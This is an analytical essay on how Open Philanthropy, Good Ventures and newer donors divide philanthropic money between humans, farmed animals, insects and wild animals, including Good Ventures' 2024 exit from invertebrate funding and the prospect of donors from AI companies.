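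Open Philanthropy gave another reason to distrust a single calculation. Some people favour humans because they doubt explicit estimates of moral weight, and testing that doubt with a formula that uses such estimates assumes the doubt is wrong.

Open Philanthropy also described a hypothetical case in which maximising expected value seems to be a mistake. Hen campaigns improve 1,000 hen-years per dollar, and a hen counts for 0.5% of a person, so each dollar does as much good as improving five human years. The funder then gets a one-off chance to improve two million human years for $1 million. This is about 1,000 times better than the usual global health grant, but less than half as good as spending more on hens. A funder maximising expected value would turn it down, but Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for taking it. It added that the first money spent on any outlook's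 priorities may often be an exceptional opportunity of this kind. That favours some grants for insects even from a funder who thinks insects probably don't matter, provided the funder finds it at all plausible that they do.

### What Open Philanthropy said it was doing

The 2018 plan started with an equal budget for each outlook, an approach it described as blunt. It then adjusted the budgets for how likely each outlook was to be right, how much was at stake according to that outlook, and deals between outlooks. The plan projected that at least half the money would go to long-term causes and about a tenth to conventional charity, but left open how much farmed animals would get. Staff would give their estimates, but the donors behind Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money, would make the final decision.

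Five years later Ariel Simnegar asked why animals didn't receive most of the near-term budget. Oehlsen replied that Open Philanthropy tried to equalise the return on the last dollar spent within its work on farmed animals, and separately within its work on people, but used something closer to worldview diversification to divide money between the two. A grant for hens therefore had to beat other grants for animals, but not grants for malaria nets. She wrote that Open Philanthropy was unsure whether it should also equalise returns across the two areas. If it became confident that it should, and the gap in returns proved large, she expected it to change the budgets after giving staff plenty of notice.

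She also said that the gap looked small, and that Open Philanthropy used lower moral weights than Rethink Priorities. Her point about the gap fits awkwardly with her diversification argument, which, if sound, would justify separate budgets almost regardless of the gap's size. If the small gap is the justification, the whole case depends on weights that she declined to publish.

Simnegar accepted that Open Philanthropy owed nobody an answer, but asked it to explain how much of welfare it thought consists of pleasure and pain, how much more it valued a unit of human welfare than an equal unit of animal welfare, and what would have to change for it to put animals first. Another reader found it strange that the funder had paid for Rethink Priorities' research on moral weights and then apparently disregarded the results. Shulman answered that research can be worth funding even if it shifts a budget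 only slightly. That explains why the funder paid for the research, but not how much the results influenced its decisions.

Simnegar's request is reasonable, because any budget implies a moral weight even if nobody states it. Suppose the next dollar frees 40 hens from cages and does ten times as much good as a dollar spent on global health, which is the top of Oehlsen's range. If Karnofsky's other old assumptions hold, a hen's year is worth 0.005 of a person's. Rethink Priorities' median is 66 times higher. The implied weight would rise if hens gain less from leaving cages than Karnofsky assumed, which may be part of Oehlsen's view. Without the inputs, outsiders can't tell whether a low weight is a considered judgement about hens or was chosen to avoid changing the budget.

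### Why Good Ventures stopped funding insects

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" worth less than 5% of its annual grants. It planned to keep increasing its giving to its main causes. Its leaders wrote that they had expanded too fast and needed to concentrate on work they had time for and felt more committed to. They said they, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that it was not a judgement on the value of the grantees' work. They also admitted that they were very likely passing up significant opportunities.

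The announcement didn't name the sub-causes, but a commenter on *An update from Good Ventures* listed the ones they knew about, including all work on wild animals and on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. The budget for farmed animals stayed the same, so money that would have gone to shrimp and insects went to other farmed animals.

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who set up Good Ventures with his wife, Cari Tuna, explained his reasons in the comments. He said that every cause took some of his energy, and took more when he lacked conviction, as he did about funding insects instead of chickens, cows or pigs. "I think I could be convinced, but I haven't been yet," he wrote, adding that he had been thinking about it for a long time. The sums were small, but the number of such areas kept growing, and he preferred that someone who felt strongly about insects take over. When others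 attributed the decision to bad publicity, he said that explanation was too narrow because his attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were also limited.

None of the four rules accounts for the donor's attention, which is also limited. Karnofsky estimated in 2016 that a cause needs one full-time employee and one to three colleagues who know enough to give useful feedback. A field that can absorb only $2 million may therefore take almost as much of a funder's time as one that can absorb $50 million, which counts against the small, neglected fields that effective altruists say they look for.

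But attention can't be the whole explanation, because Moskovitz was also unconvinced about insects. In the invented budget, this is like putting little credence in the outlook that favours insects and moving the 25 units to hens. By the figures used there, the move does about 18% more good for hens but loses almost nine tenths of the budget's good as judged by someone who counts insects. People who didn't yet know which outlook they would hold would probably refuse this trade, unless they thought the insect outlook hardly plausible.

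One critic in the thread, who follows the animal movement, argued that the most promising projects, such as shrimp stunning, exist only because effective altruists used to be comfortable with strange ideas, while other groups were already running chicken campaigns. Another critic, Oliver Habryka, had dismissed the high figures for bees but defended research on invertebrates and wild animals. He said that open inquiry into neglected questions had attracted other wealthy donors, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz doubted that, and neither of them had data. Still, Habryka's position shows that someone can think insects matter very little and want research on them to continue.

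In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to funding some of the work it had dropped, including research on whether AI systems could deserve moral concern. Its list of reopened areas didn't include invertebrates or wild animals.

Most of the replacement money came from the Navigation Fund, another large foundation. It planned to fill the funding gap in wild animal welfare at least until the end of 2026, according to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, and committed to sustain Rethink Priorities' work on insects over the same period. Rethink Priorities expected to spend about $915,000 on invertebrates up to the end of 2026, all of it from donations earmarked for that work. It couldn't add unrestricted money, partly because several of the main donors who gave that money didn't want it spent on invertebrates.

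### New donors in 2026

By 2026, Coefficient Giving put somewhat less emphasis on diversification when describing itself. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that it has historically tried to equalise returns "within and sometimes across cause areas". The letter doesn't explain when "sometimes" applies, so it only partly answers the question Oehlsen left open. It still describes hard budget choices between worldviews, but the chief executive, Alexander Berger, wants staff to spend less time deciding where the last dollar goes and more time building organisations that don't exist yet. He says many of the best grants came after staff had found a founder or helped start a charity. That approach should help most in fields with few organisations, such as insect welfare, if the funder is willing to enter them.

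Rethink Priorities has begun a series of posts about a "Cross-Cause Fund" and how to divide money when it is unclear what matters most. It also sought $825,000 to expand its work on comparing causes in 2026, and planned to finish by recommending how to divide money among them.

Both groups expect a lot of new money. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, and Berger expects the AI boom to produce many more philanthropists. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that charities were courting Anthropic and OpenAI employees before the companies went public. Many of these employees have ties to effective altruism, so work on shrimp and wild animals could receive gifts that would normally go to universities and hospitals.

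*The $120 Million Question* estimates that the four largest funds in effective animal advocacy could use about $120 million more in a year, six times the Animal Welfare Fund's target for 2026. The estimate accompanies an appeal to donors from Anthropic, so it may be optimistic. Of the extra money, 50% to 60% would go to expanding work with a record of success, 30% to 40% to testing new ideas, and the rest to building up the movement. Insect projects would mostly have to compete for the share set aside for new ideas, since hardly anyone has tested a way to help insects.

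More donors won't necessarily bring a wider range of views to grant decisions. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how Coefficient Giving now offers separate funds for causes such as global health, AI safety and animal welfare, and seeks donors who can give more than $250,000 a year. Because staff choose each fund's grants, a donor who joins the animal fund has chosen animals over malaria nets but leaves the choice between hens and insects to the staff.

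Major donors to aquatic animal work have kept more control over which groups they fund. According to *Aquatic animal funding recommendations*, members of a donor circle run by Farmed Animal Funders spent six months in 2025 studying the field and assessing proposals together. They and allied donors then supported ten groups, though not every donor funded every group. This meant the members could share research without first agreeing on how much shrimp matter.

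This arrangement resembles worldview diversification, except that each outlook receives money in proportion to its supporters' wealth instead of how plausible funders find it. Aquatic animals get only 11% of global farmed animal philanthropy, although farms kill about 440 billion shrimp and 100 billion fish a year. Insects depend on even fewer donors, and the Navigation Fund has announced commitments to insects and wild animals only through the end of 2026.
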